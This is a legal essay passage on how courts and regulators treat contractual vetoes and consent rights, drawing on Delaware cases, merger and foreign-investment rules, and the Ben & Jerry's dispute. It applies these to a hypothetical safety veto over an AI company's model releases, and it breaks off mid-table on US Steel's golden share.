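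Since the Victorian case Doherty v Allman, English judges have usually granted a final injunction to stop a company breaking an express promise not to do something, without weighing up who would suffer more. Before granting an injunction ahead of trial, they generally still ask whether damages would be enough.

### A $78 million claim and a $300,000 award

Fletcher International, a hedge fund, invested $70 million in preferred stock of ION Geophysical, a Houston company that supplies technology for oil exploration. Fletcher got no board seats, but ION's wholly owned subsidiaries could not issue any security without Fletcher's consent.

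By 2009 ION was running out of cash. BGP, a Chinese state-owned company, agreed to buy 19.99% of ION's stock and form a joint venture with it. The Bank of China would lend ION $40 million to keep it going until the deal closed. ION's existing loan agreement limited how much the parent company could borrow, so a Luxembourg subsidiary borrowed $10 million of the total. The subsidiary issued a note that the lender could convert into ION stock, and nobody asked for Fletcher's consent.

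ION announced the deal on 23 October 2009. Strine (2013), in *Fletcher International, Ltd. v. ION Geophysical Corporation*, reports that the fund's staff noted a rise of as much as 47% in ION's share price, and that the fund bought more ION securities. The fund waited a month to sue and almost another month to ask for a ruling. Vice Chancellor Parsons heard the argument on 19 January 2010 and ruled on 24 March, the day before the deal was due to close.

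Parsons thought Fletcher would probably prove a breach, but he refused to stop the deal or make ION repay the loan. An injunction might have wrecked the rescue and caused ION to default on its debts. A court could work out later what ION would have paid for the consent, so damages would be enough. And Fletcher had been slow. (This seems to be the 2010 decision that led NVCA's drafters to add "null and void ab initio" to their model charter.)

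In May, Parsons held that ION had violated Fletcher's consent right, because a note that converts into stock is a security. A year later, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Fletcher International, Ltd. v. ION Geophysical Corp* (2011), the court declined to expand Fletcher's rights further. The remaining question was how much the lost consent was worth.

The court imagined that ION had asked for consent in October 2009 and tried to work out what the two sides would have agreed. Fletcher said it would have demanded better terms on its preferred stock, worth $78 million, in return for consenting to a $40 million loan. ION faced bankruptcy without the deal and would supposedly have paid anything for Fletcher's consent.

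Strine rejected this, mainly because Fletcher had left out the other people who would have been involved:

- BGP could have walked away, and Fletcher's demands would have reduced the value of BGP's new stake.
- ION's existing banks had to approve any increase in Fletcher's dividend. They had agreed to the new loan themselves for a fee of only 0.25% of what ION owed them.
- Fletcher had nearly two thirds of its portfolio in ION, so it would probably have been ruined along with the company.

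ION could also have avoided the consent right by making the note non-convertible, so that it was not a security, or by persuading the banks to let the parent borrow the whole $40 million. Strine compared Fletcher to a man with a bomb in a vault whose intended victims are already outside, ready to push the door shut, because these options left Fletcher with little leverage.

But changing the deal at that stage would probably have cost hundreds of thousands of dollars in professional fees, and ION would have preferred to pay Fletcher a reasonable amount. Strine set the amount at 0.75% of the $40 million, or $300,000. Fletcher had asked for 260 times as much. ION had paid its banks 0.75% for a different consent that June and 0.25% for this one.

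The award came in December 2013, four years after Fletcher sued and more than a year after it filed for bankruptcy. Strine admitted that the imagined negotiation was full of uncertainty. He thought injunctions were generally a better remedy for breaches of consent rights, if the court could act quickly enough.

The award could easily have been smaller. Strine cited Zimmerman v. Crothall, decided earlier that year, in which a company repeatedly broke a consent right and the holder got $1 because the transactions were fair and had helped him. Fletcher had also gained from the deal it complained about, so its $300,000 compensated it only for lost bargaining power. A company confident that its deal will make the holder richer might reasonably expect to pay little for breaking the consent right.

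English courts also sometimes value a lost right by imagining what the parties would have negotiated for it. In 2018 the UK Supreme Court limited this method to breaches that take away something like a valuable asset, such as a property right or control of confidential information.

### Asked, refused and ignored

ION never asked for consent. Red Leaf Resources asked the hedge fund Xerion, which had vetoes in the company, and went ahead after Xerion refused.

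Red Leaf was trying to extract oil from shale. In 2012 a subsidiary of the oil company Total joined it in a venture, promised $160 million for a pilot project in Utah, and got a seat on Red Leaf's board. In 2016 Total wanted to leave. The two sides agreed that Total would pay $85 million and give back its Red Leaf shares.

Red Leaf's general counsel and its outside lawyers concluded that the settlement needed Xerion's consent because it benefited an affiliate of a director. Laster (2019) recounts in *PWP Xerion Holdings III LLC v. Red Leaf Resources, Inc* that Red Leaf asked for consent on 31 January 2017 and Xerion refused. The next day, the general counsel asked the outside lawyers whether they could write an opinion that no consent was necessary if Total's director resigned, but he didn't resign. Xerion offered to consent if Red Leaf returned some capital to its investors, but Red Leaf's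 largest common stockholder objected and the talks failed.

Total's draft of the settlement required a legal opinion that Red Leaf had all the necessary stockholder approvals. Red Leaf tried to remove this requirement, but Total put most of it back. The outside lawyers then delivered an opinion that the settlement didn't violate Xerion's rights, but gave no reasoning. The companies signed and closed the settlement on the same day, 28 March. Xerion sued two days later, too late to stop the closing.

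In October 2019, more than two and a half years later, Laster ruled without a trial that Red Leaf had breached two of Xerion's veto rights. He rejected Red Leaf's argument that its directors had acted in good faith, because good faith is not a defense to breach of contract. Xerion's own director had voted for the settlement on condition that Xerion consented. Laster held that Xerion could still refuse as a stockholder, though the vote might affect damages, which he left for later. A court that copied Strine's method might also consider Xerion's offer to consent in return for capital.

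One of the two vetoes covered changes to the business plan. Red Leaf's directors and officers all testified, in nearly identical words, that the plan was to develop, commercialize and license its technology. By that description, dropping Total and the Utah project did not change the plan. But management had circulated a new nineteen-page presentation titled "Business Plan", and Laster relied on the company's documents instead of the testimony. An AI company might similarly describe a disputed release as routine model improvement, so the holder of a safety veto would want access to internal launch plans.

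Red Leaf avoided breaking a third veto, over buying back its own shares, by making the return of Total's shares conditional on Xerion's consent. Xerion's vetoes covered "authorizing" an act as well as "effecting" it, so Red Leaf broke the other two when its board approved the settlement. If a release veto used both verbs, a safety holder could sue as soon as the board approved the launch, provided the holder found out.

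### What the word "void" can do

An act that merely lacks a necessary approval is ordinarily voidable, so the company can defend itself with laches or acquiescence. DLA Piper (2026) notes that this is why laches applied in the Moelis case. Two recent cases show that a contract can rule out these defences, at least in a limited liability company (LLC), which Delaware law lets members organize largely by contract.

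CompoSecure, an LLC that makes metal payment cards, had promised a sales company called CardUX a 15% commission on sales to agreed customers. CompoSecure then won a large order from Amazon without CardUX's help, and still owed the commission. It tried to avoid paying by citing its own LLC agreement, which required board and investor approval for certain acts and made unapproved acts "void and of no force or effect whatsoever". The Delaware Supreme Court held in 2018 that these words would override the ordinary rule, as Valihura (2023) explains in *Holifield v. XRI Investment Holdings LLC*. If the approval clause covered the commission deal, the deal was void and nothing CompoSecure did afterwards could ratify it.

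The Supreme Court sent the case back to Laster to decide whether the clause applied. It did so reluctantly, because he had already argued persuasively that CompoSecure didn't deserve to win. Laster (2019), in *Report on Remand*, found that the clause didn't apply, because the deal did not require CompoSecure to spend more than $500,000 in any financial year. CompoSecure therefore lost, but the decision left the Supreme Court's reading of "void" in place.

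The second case concerned XRI, a water recycling LLC whose agreement barred most transfers of its members' stakes and called any forbidden transfer "void". In 2018 a co-founder, Gregory Holifield, transferred his stake to another company he owned as part of a $3.5 million loan deal. XRI's chief executive had helped him plan the loan. XRI's lawyers had the full documents by April 2019 and soon concluded that he had broken the agreement. But XRI did nothing for eighteen months, because its majority owner thought the issue wasn't worth the trouble.

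Laster, the trial judge, found that XRI had acquiesced in Holifield's transfer, which would ordinarily have let the transfer stand. He ruled against Holifield only because the agreement used the word "void", and he urged the Supreme Court to change the law so that private parties couldn't contract out of equitable defences. The Supreme Court refused in 2023. Valihura cited Delaware's policy of giving LLC agreements the greatest possible effect. In 2021, the legislature had also responded to the CompoSecure decision by letting LLCs ratify their own void acts, but it hadn't extended this to transfers by members.

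So this wording might have protected Lehman, the investor that stayed silent while Spanish Broadcasting borrowed, if the same rule applied to corporations, which isn't certain. Delaware courts have long treated stock issued in breach of a corporation's charter as void, but a side contract may have less force. Richards, Layton & Finger (2020) describes a case in which the court found shares void under a stockholder agreement but left open whether a breach of contract normally has that effect. The other side had not contested the claim that the agreement had the same force as the charter.

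Corporations can also ratify many defective acts under section 204 of the Delaware Code, or ask a judge to validate them under section 205. This is less of a threat to a holder who has clearly said no. In Nguyen v. View (2017), a judge refused to let a company use section 204 to ratify a financing that a stockholder with the necessary vote had deliberately rejected.

The word "void" can also have unwelcome effects. CompoSecure tried to use its investors' protection to get out of its own bad bargain. Suppose Tern licenses a model to a hospital group without the safety holder's consent and later regrets the price. If such releases are void, Tern could argue that the licence never existed, even though the holder does not object to the hospitals using the model.

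### From a loan to a launch

ION needed its banks' approval for the loan, and Total wanted a legal opinion before it would settle with Red Leaf, but both deals closed without the holder's consent. A model launch, unlike a share issue or a merger, doesn't involve even these checks, so Tern could release a model in an afternoon.

Delay in court matters more for the same reason. In Fletcher, 91 days passed between the request for a ruling and the decision. If Tern had released a model on the day of the request, people could have been using it for three months by the time the court ruled. A court could issue a restraining order within days, but that is still too late if the holder learns of the release from the public announcement.

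A judge's options afterwards depend on how Tern released the model. If Tern runs the model on its own servers and customers send in requests, the judge can order Tern to switch off access, and Tern could comply within hours. This would prevent further use, but it couldn't take back what the model had already produced. Someone who had used it to write a working cyberattack would still have the code, and a competitor could still train its own model on the answers it had collected.

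Switching off access also becomes harder to justify over time. After three months, businesses may have built products on the model, and the judge would have to consider the harm to them as well as to Tern. The safety holder therefore has the best chance of getting an order before businesses rely on the model.

A breach is much harder to remedy if Tern has published the model's weights. Tern can delete its own download page, but strangers in many countries may already have copies. A Delaware injunction binds Tern, its staff and those who knowingly act with it, but not everyone who has downloaded the file. Rescission wouldn't help because Tern can't get the copies back.

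A declaration that the release was void might still lead companies that had built products on the weights to stop using them, because their licence could be invalid, but it would not stop anyone who wanted to use the weights for a crime.

Nobody can reverse the release, which is also the holder's best argument for an early injunction. ION could repay a loan and a court could put a price on Fletcher's consent, but no later order could give Tern back sole control of its weights.

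Damages would probably do little to deter Tern. If a non-profit with a golden share refuses consent and Tern publishes the weights anyway, the non-profit loses almost nothing that a court can measure, because the share was never worth more than a dollar. If someone later uses the model to help attack a power station, the loss falls on other people.

Strine's imagined negotiation wouldn't help much either. If the non-profit says it would have refused any sum, the judge has no price to award. ION made a similar argument about Fletcher, saying that a holder with impossible demands would have got nothing because everyone would have worked around it. If the non-profit had offered to consent in return for a $5 million donation to safety research, the judge would have a figure, but Tern could argue that money was an adequate remedy and no injunction was needed. A safety holder that wants injunctions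 should therefore avoid selling its consent.

Because the non-profit would lose no money, it should find it easier to show that damages are inadequate. But a judge might conclude that the non-profit itself faces no harm, or only speculative harm. In 2022, a federal judge in New York denied Ben & Jerry's independent board an injunction against the company's parent because the board hadn't shown irreparable harm.

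### Agreeing on the remedy in advance

Contracts often try to settle this problem with a clause in which the parties agree that a breach would cause irreparable harm and that the other side may ask for specific performance, a court order to do what the contract promises. Delaware's LLC statute expressly allows such clauses, as Valihura notes. In disputes over corporations, too, Delaware judges often accept the clause as enough to show irreparable harm, but they can still refuse the order. In XRI, Laster argued for changing the law on "void" acts partly because parties generally can't take away a court's flexibility over remedies.

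Such a clause would have addressed only one of Parsons's three reasons for refusing Fletcher an injunction, which was that damages would be enough. It wouldn't have reduced the risk of ION going bankrupt or excused Fletcher's delay.

A safety holder would probably have a better chance of winning an injunction against a financially healthy AI company. If Tern has plenty of cash, a delay of a few weeks means losing some revenue and perhaps its lead over a competitor. If Tern is almost out of cash and its investors will pay the next instalment only after a launch, it can argue, as ION did, that an injunction would destroy it. The judge might then have to choose between a certain bankruptcy and a risk that experts disagree about.

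The clause can also say that the holder needn't post a bond. A judge may still require one, but might well set it low if Tern agreed to this in advance.

An injunction would considerably increase the penalties for going ahead. ION's breach cost it $300,000 plus interest and legal fees. If Tern released a model despite an injunction, the judge could hold it in contempt, fine the company and the people responsible, and even jail those people. This threat can deter a release only if the holder gets the injunction first, so the veto should come with a right to notice early enough for a hearing. Even a week might be enough for a restraining order if the holder already has the test results and a lawyer ready to file.

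## What duties and regulatory burdens fall on the holder of a veto?

If Kestrel's fund refuses to let the electronic lock go on sale, the founders may lose a year's profit. They usually can't sue the fund for that loss, because a stockholder in a Delaware company may use its rights for its own benefit. But a controlling stockholder, or controller, owes fiduciary duties, so it must not use its power over the company to enrich itself at the other stockholders' expense. Anyone with more than half the votes is a controller. A smaller stockholder can become one if it has enough power in practice, and people who lost money because of a veto have argued that the veto gave its holder that power.

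Regulators and accountants have their own definitions of control, and some of those cover vetoes more readily than Delaware law does.

### ReliaStar and the dividends

ReliaStar was the largest investor in Superior Vision Services, which sold insurance for eye care, and owned 44% of its stock. Under the investment contracts, the company couldn't pay a dividend unless investors with two thirds of the shares agreed, so ReliaStar alone could block any dividend.

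In *Superior Vision Services, Inc. v. ReliaStar Life Insurance Company*, Noble (2006) recounts Superior Vision's complaint against ReliaStar, a large stockholder. In October 2004 the board unanimously approved a dividend of $1.30 a share. ReliaStar refused at first, and allegedly consented only after another large stockholder promised to support a sale of the company. In July 2005 the board approved two more dividends, totalling $1.21 a share. ReliaStar refused, although every other investor agreed, and the company sued.

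Vice Chancellor Noble dismissed the case. He accepted that ReliaStar had actual control over whether the company paid dividends. But in earlier Delaware cases, minority controllers had exercised control by dominating the board, and this board had made its own decisions. ReliaStar's power came from a contract it had negotiated when it invested. If using that contract made ReliaStar a controller, any large investor with a strong contractual right would have to consider everyone else's interests before using it.

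The company also argued that ReliaStar needed a good reason to refuse. Delaware law implies a duty of good faith in every contract, but Noble wouldn't use it to add a reasonableness test. The same contracts barred investors from unreasonably withholding consent to certain loans, so the drafters could have written such a limit for dividends but didn't. A release clause without that limit would give the holder of a safety veto the same freedom, though an AI company might well insist on including the limit.

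Noble did leave an opening. A large investor might become a controller if it used its contractual rights to coerce the board.

### How Georgetown ran Basho out of money

Basho Technologies made database software and spent more than it earned. In June 2012 Georgetown, an investment company run by the lawyer Chester Davenport, put $5 million into Basho's Series F preferred stock. Georgetown held most of the series, so Basho needed Georgetown's consent to issue any stock that ranked equal to or above Series F. This consent right is a standard item on NVCA's list.

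Laster (2018), in *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC*, describes how Georgetown used it:

- In autumn 2012 a venture firm offered to invest $10 million. Georgetown refused consent, and Basho had to accept a loan of up to $7.5 million instead, almost all of it from Georgetown.
- Georgetown also blocked a $3.75 million investment by one of Basho's customers until the board had approved the loan.
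- Georgetown had promised to pay out the loan within fifteen business days of each request. It took seven weeks over the second request, which Davenport privately described as a way to make management cooperate.
- In November 2013 another firm, Southeast, offered better terms than Georgetown's own latest proposal. Davenport told his team to "play along with them until time runs out." He alternated between supporting the deal and attacking it. Southeast also struggled to line up its own investors, and it dropped out in January 2014.

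By then Basho's chairman doubted that the company could pay its staff. Georgetown proposed a Series G financing and gave the board less than twenty hours to answer, and the board accepted. Georgetown would invest $10 million, including $7.5 million from converting the old loan into stock. In return it would get a majority of the votes, four of the seven board seats and, in most cases, a first claim worth twice its investment.

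Laster held that Georgetown had controlled Basho for purposes of that financing, even though it didn't yet have a majority. Georgetown and Davenport therefore had to prove that the deal was entirely fair, and they failed. He ordered them to pay $17,490,650 plus interest. He also ordered them and a Georgetown employee on the board to pay $2,778,228 for what they did after the financing. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the judgment in *Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC* (2019). Basho had gone into receivership in 2017, and its shares were worthless.

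In a footnote, Laster reassured venture investors that refusing consent alone wouldn't have made Georgetown a controller. Georgetown had also withheld the loan money, misled other directors, interfered with management, manipulated the company's search for investors and threatened people who resisted. ReliaStar had also allegedly traded its consent for a favour, but Superior Vision didn't depend on ReliaStar for cash and its board could still decide independently.

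A release veto could form part of a similar squeeze. Suppose the venture fund in Tern, the AI company, can veto both releases and new stock. It refuses a release on safety grounds, and Tern loses the revenue it was counting on. The fund then blocks other investors and offers to rescue Tern in return for most of the company. A judge would have good reason to doubt the fund's concern for safety. A non-profit's refusal could damage Tern's finances just as much, but a non-profit with no money to lend and no right to buy more stock would be much harder to accuse of refusing for profit. The safety veto should therefore go to someone who has no say over Tern's funding.

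### Delaware's new definition

Delaware's legislature narrowed the meaning of control in March 2025 through Senate Bill 21. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, a controlling stockholder is now one of the following:

- someone who owns or controls a majority of the votes for directors;
- someone with a right to have a majority of the board elected from people they choose;
- someone with at least a third of the votes, plus managerial authority, whose power is equivalent to that of a majority owner.

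No one else is a controller under the section. A golden share that carries no vote in electing directors meets none of these tests, and neither does the 30% stake held by Tern's fund. A mission trust that chose most of the directors would be a controller even if it had no vetoes.

Georgetown might not have been a controller under this definition. It chose only two directors before the Series G financing, so a court would have had to find that it had a third of the votes and managerial authority. Davenport would still have owed duties as a director. The statute also preserves claims that a stockholder knowingly helped directors breach their duties, so a veto holder that isn't a controller can still be sued for behaviour like Georgetown's.

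The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments, including their application to earlier deals, in Rutledge v. Clearway on 27 February 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). The case concerned whether the legislature could change the rules, so it gives little guidance on how much managerial authority a one-third stockholder needs.

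Lawyers still disagree about the definition of a controlling stockholder, and some professors think judges can impose duties on controllers who fall outside it. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) rejects this view, partly because courts would have to develop two sets of rules for the same kind of deal. Fisch (2025), in *Contract Rights and Control*, objects that the definition focuses on electing directors, even though a contract under section 122(18) can now let a stockholder displace the board's authority directly.

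Judges also disagree about the theory behind Basho, that a stockholder can control a company for one transaction only. *The Lost History of Transaction-Specific Control* (Pollman and Will, 2025) criticises the theory as an invention of recent decades, and Will sits on the same court as Laster. The Delaware Supreme Court has accepted the theory but requires proof that the stockholder actually controlled the board during the transaction (Mondaq, *Delaware Supreme Court Confirms Potential Control Is Not Enough*). A non-profit that only refuses releases could defend itself fairly easily under that test too.

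A safety-only veto probably doesn't make its holder a controller in Delaware. Even if a court disagreed, the holder wouldn't owe damages for an honest mistake about a model, because the amendments protect controllers from damages for mere carelessness. A plaintiff would more likely argue that the holder was disloyal because it put the public ahead of the other stockholders, an awkward accusation for a holder whose job is to protect the public. The holder can reduce this risk by holding a share that carries no vote for directors and by having the charter state the veto's purpose.

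### The same refusal from a director

ReliaStar acted in both roles. It had appointed two of Superior Vision's five directors, and they voted for the July 2005 dividends that ReliaStar then blocked as an investor. Two months earlier, the same directors had voted against a different dividend, saying they needed more information about the company's finances. That dividend failed because it needed four votes and got three. Noble didn't consider whether the directors had acted properly, because the company had sued only over ReliaStar's use of its contractual rights. The directors owed duties to the company when they voted, but ReliaStar could refuse consent as an investor for its own reasons.

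If the head of the non-profit joins Tern's board and votes against a release, stockholders can claim that she breached her duties as a director. They have a much weaker claim if the non-profit instead refuses consent as a stockholder. But a court may find it hard to separate the two roles if she makes both decisions, as Davenport did at Basho. The non-profit would do better to have someone outside Tern's board decide on consent. That person would need a separate right to see the test results, because a director can't always share board papers with the organisation that appointed her.

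English law can also treat someone whose instructions the directors usually follow as a "shadow director", who can owe duties to the company. Refusing a release isn't an instruction to the board, but a veto holder that regularly told Tern's directors how to train and price their models would risk becoming a shadow director.

### Merger control in Europe and Britain

Regulators don't have to follow Delaware's definition of control. *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) surveys American statutes that use control to regulate powerful investors, and finds that the test is generally practical power from any source. In banking, for example, it reports that the Federal Reserve can presume control from a stake as low as 5% combined with other links, such as contractual vetoes over operating decisions.

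In the European Union, a business that gains control of another may have to notify the European Commission and wait for approval before completing the deal. Under the Commission's Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice (reprinted in European Commission, 2021), a minority shareholder can have joint control if it can block a company's strategic commercial decisions, even if it never does so. The usual examples are vetoes over the budget, the business plan, major investments and the appointment of senior managers. A veto over winding up or selling the company is an ordinary minority protection and doesn't give the shareholder control.

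The Notice also covers vetoes that matter because of the market a company is in. One example is a veto over a joint venture's choice of technology, where technology is central to its business. Another is a veto over new product lines in a market with differentiated products and a lot of innovation. The Commission may treat such a veto as an important element in finding joint control.

A veto over all of Tern's new models closely resembles the second example, because AI is an innovative market and models are nearly all that Tern sells. Tern could reply that the example concerns product lines that a venture is going to develop, whereas a release veto leaves Tern free to develop any model and use it internally. It could add that a new version of an existing model may not be a new product line, and that the veto is only one element in the assessment. These arguments would be weak if the holder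 could refuse any model for any reason, because Tern can't set much of a commercial strategy for a product it isn't allowed to sell.

More helpfully for a safety holder, a veto can confer joint control under the Notice only if it relates to strategic commercial policy, senior management, the budget or the business plan. If the non-profit could refuse only models that failed a defined safety test, and Tern chose the prices, customers and launch dates for the rest, the veto probably wouldn't confer control. The technology example suggests that, as a further precaution, the holder should judge test results but not choose the methods Tern uses to build its models.

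A small non-profit may have nothing to notify under EU merger rules. The rules apply to acquirers that run a business or already control one, and only when the businesses involved are large enough. A venture fund with other companies in its portfolio is more likely to have to notify.

Britain can intervene at a lower level of influence. Its Competition and Markets Authority can review a deal that gives one business "material influence" over another's policy. It can consider board seats and agreements as well as shares, and it has examined cloud companies' stakes in AI developers on this basis. Competition Policy International gives an older example of how British and EU law differ. The European Commission had no power to investigate Ryanair's 29% stake in its rival Aer Lingus, but the British authority of the time said it would investigate.

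A general release veto could easily amount to material influence over an AI company, because deciding what to release is a large part of its policy. The case is less clear for a safety-only veto, though a finding of material influence seems more likely if the holder also has a large stake, a board seat or a supply contract. Narrow safety criteria would reduce that risk. For the merger rules to apply, the holder must also carry on a business, and the deal must pass a test of size or market share. A rival AI company would be the worst choice of holder, since it could use the veto to delay a competing model.

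Other countries may reach different answers. The International Competition Network's *MWG Survey Report Joint Ventures* (2022), which surveyed competition authorities, found that about 70% of jurisdictions tied joint control to voting and veto rights.

### A foreign safety holder

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business. It can demand conditions, and the president can block a deal. Under the rules that Laster quotes, control is the power to decide important matters, and it can come from a contract or a "special share". In some of the rules' examples, the rights attached to a stake matter more than its size.

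| Foreign investor's stake | Rights that come with it | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | Can terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
| 13% | One of seven directors, and only standard minority protections | No |

The rules list six standard protections, such as blocking a sale of all the company's assets or a change to the investor's class of stock. A release veto isn't one of them, so the Committee would have to consider it case by case. It resembles several items on the list of important matters, which includes choosing new business lines, transferring the company's main intangible assets and setting policy on secret technical information. A decision to publish Tern's weights arguably involves the last two.

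A London institute that held Tern's golden share should therefore assume that the Committee might treat its veto as control, even if the veto covered only safety. A narrow safety test would help less than it does under merger rules, because the Committee is concerned with national security and may worry about a foreign body that can delay an American AI model, whatever that body's motives. The Committee can also review a foreign investment that doesn't give control if the company has critical technology and the investor gets access to non-public technical information, which the holder of a safety veto would probably need. The surest solution is to choose an American holder that no foreign person controls.

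### Whose accounts Tern appears in

A company that controls another normally has to include the other's assets, debts and sales in its own accounts. Under the accounting standard IFRS 10, control requires exposure to a company's returns as well as power over its activities. A non-profit whose golden share pays almost nothing would have very little exposure, so it almost certainly wouldn't have to include Tern in its accounts.

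The veto could cause more trouble for Tern's main owner. Suppose a large software company owned 60% of Tern and included Tern in its own accounts. A protective right wouldn't normally change that. Such rights typically concern fundamental changes to a business or apply only in exceptional circumstances. American accounting rules distinguish them from participating rights, which let a minority owner take part in ordinary business decisions, such as setting the budget. Participating rights can stop the majority owner from including the company in its accounts.

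If the non-profit had to approve every routine release, an auditor could reasonably decide that the software company alone no longer controlled Tern's main activity. If the non-profit could refuse only models that failed a test for dangerous capabilities, and failures were rare, the veto would look protective. The software company might therefore insist on a narrow veto just to keep Tern's sales in its own accounts.

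## How have vetoes worked when they protected a mission, a workforce or patients?

A few people and institutions already hold vetoes that protect something other than an investment. Since 2000, independent directors at Ben & Jerry's have had a say over new products to protect the company's social mission. The American government can stop US Steel from closing plants. Drug companies can often halt a joint trial if patients are in danger, and some foundations own a single share that lets them block a company's sale. The Ben & Jerry's directors and the government have both used their powers publicly, with very different results.

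### The ice cream board

Ben & Jerry's was known for political campaigning when the consumer goods group Unilever bought it. The company's announcement valued the deal at $326 million and said Ben & Jerry's would operate separately (Ben & Jerry's, 2000).

The merger agreement created a board on which independent directors held most of the seats and chose their own successors. Unilever could appoint only one director. The board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. The Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief that the company's charity filed jointly with the independent directors, quotes some of the terms. The board could prevent any action by Ben & Jerry's chief executive in these areas:

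- introducing new products;
- changing product standards and specifications;
- approving the content of marketing materials;
- licensing the trademark or using it in other ways.

The item on new products is almost a veto over launches. If the chief executive wanted to sell a flavour that the directors thought betrayed the mission, the directors could block it without owning any stock.

The agreement also protected the directors' seats. The owner had to remove an independent director if most of the independent directors asked in writing, and could not remove one otherwise. Unilever's chief counsel at the time, Ronald Soiefer, said this permanence set the deal apart: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

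But the directors had less power over the chief executive, the person they were supposed to restrain. Unilever only had to consult them in good faith before replacing him or her.

Another problem was that the independent directors were not parties to the agreement. *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (Cohen, 2022), filed in court, includes a copy. The parties were a Unilever subsidiary, a shell company created for the merger, and Ben & Jerry's itself. Once the merger closed, Unilever owned Ben & Jerry's, so an owner had made the promises to a company it controlled.

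For about twenty years this didn't seem to matter. According to the brief, the directors kept a Vermont factory open, resisted cheaper ingredients and adopted standards that excluded genetically modified ones.

### The decision on Israel

In 2021 Ben & Jerry's directors voted to stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. The company, which sold there through an Israeli licensee, announced that it would not renew the licence. According to the brief, Unilever supported the decision at first, but Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that the directors acted over Unilever's objections.

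Opponents of the decision boycotted Unilever, and several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in the company. *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk*, by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, draws a warning for AI companies from the case. It estimates that Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion within a short period. Gioino estimates a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. Unilever also warned investors about rising costs within days of the announcement, so neither figure measures the effect of the boycott alone.

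In 2022 Unilever permanently transferred the rights to the Ben & Jerry's brand in Israel and the territories it controls to the licensee, without the agreement of Ben & Jerry's directors. The directors had wanted to end sales in the West Bank, but after the transfer there was no licence left for them to refuse. Unilever's position was that it had kept responsibility for financial and operational decisions. The item on trademarks may not have helped the directors much, because it covered actions by Ben & Jerry's chief executive, and Unilever had made this deal itself.

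They sued, failed to get an injunction, and settled with Unilever in December 2022. The licensee kept its rights, but Unilever promised, according to the brief, to respect the board's authority, to give $5 million to groups chosen by the board's chair, and to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to an organisation that supports Palestinian farmers.

### How the directors lost their seats

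The settlement held for about a year. In December 2023 the directors and Ben & Jerry's management proposed a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. According to the brief, Unilever blocked it and threatened to dismantle the board and sue individual directors. The directors went back to court in November 2024, and later added a claim that Unilever had forced out the chief executive, David Stever, for cooperating with them. By their account, Unilever gave them four days to respond to its plan to replace him. Unilever denies censoring Ben & Jerry's and says Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026).

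In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream business as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. It kept 19.9% of the new company (Reuters, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company*, 2026). Magnum had told investors that the governance of Ben & Jerry's would not change.

The brief describes what Magnum did within days of the split. It adopted new eligibility rules, including a nine-year limit that counted years already served and a code of conduct that directors had to sign. It removed the chair, Anuradha Mittal, at once and told two other directors they would be out by the end of the year. It refused to seat a new director the existing ones had chosen, although its chief executive had just called his appointment "excellent news". It also threatened to stop funding the foundation unless the trustees accepted term limits and restrictions on criticising Magnum.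 This was a serious threat because the foundation had received more than $68 million from Unilever over twenty-four years.

The directors argue that the merger agreement forbids any removal they haven't requested, including one labelled a disqualification. They add that most of the directors Magnum removed had served less than nine years. Unilever and Magnum reply that they amended the bylaws properly and that the directors had waived any right to object. BakeryandSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026) summarises their defence as a lawful application of the governance rules. The merger agreement gives their defence some support because it bars "ineligible" directors from election, but it sets no maximum term.

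Magnum has also accused Mittal of being "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional", according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Mittal is suing both companies for defamation and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights.

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel, in New York, dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He held that the merger agreement's "plain meaning" gave neither the independent directors nor the foundation a right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue in their own names over payments they say Unilever missed under the 2022 settlement. Magnum replaces Unilever as the main defendant.

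Five days later, Ben & Jerry's named three new directors to the independent board and signalled it would replace the foundation entirely. Ben Cohen, a co-founder of the company, told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had added the directors improperly. A spokesperson said the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the right governance under the merger agreement.

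The surviving claims could still embarrass Magnum. But after the ruling, the obvious party to enforce the promise about removals is Magnum's own subsidiary, Ben & Jerry's. The agreement still includes the power to stop new products, though that power now belongs to a board whose newest members the company chose.

The holder of a safety veto would avoid some of these disputes because its job would be narrower. A "social mission" can cover decisions about a factory, a recipe or a war, so the directors and the owner were always likely to disagree about how far it went. A test for dangerous capabilities would leave less to argue about, though it would not have protected the directors' seats.

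### US Steel and the Granite City plant

Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to buy US Steel in December 2023. President Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025 on national security grounds, and President Trump allowed it that June on conditions that included a golden share for the American government. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues (2025), in *Nippon Steel and U.S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, explain that the share pays no dividends and that the government can't transfer it. It lets the government appoint one director and veto listed actions.

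Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the clause as US Steel first filed it. Its opening closely follows the NVCA's model charter, including the optional words that void any act taken without consent. Unlike most American investors' lists of matters that need consent, this one covers operations in detail.

| Action that needs consent | How easily can US Steel tell whether it applies? |
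|---|---|
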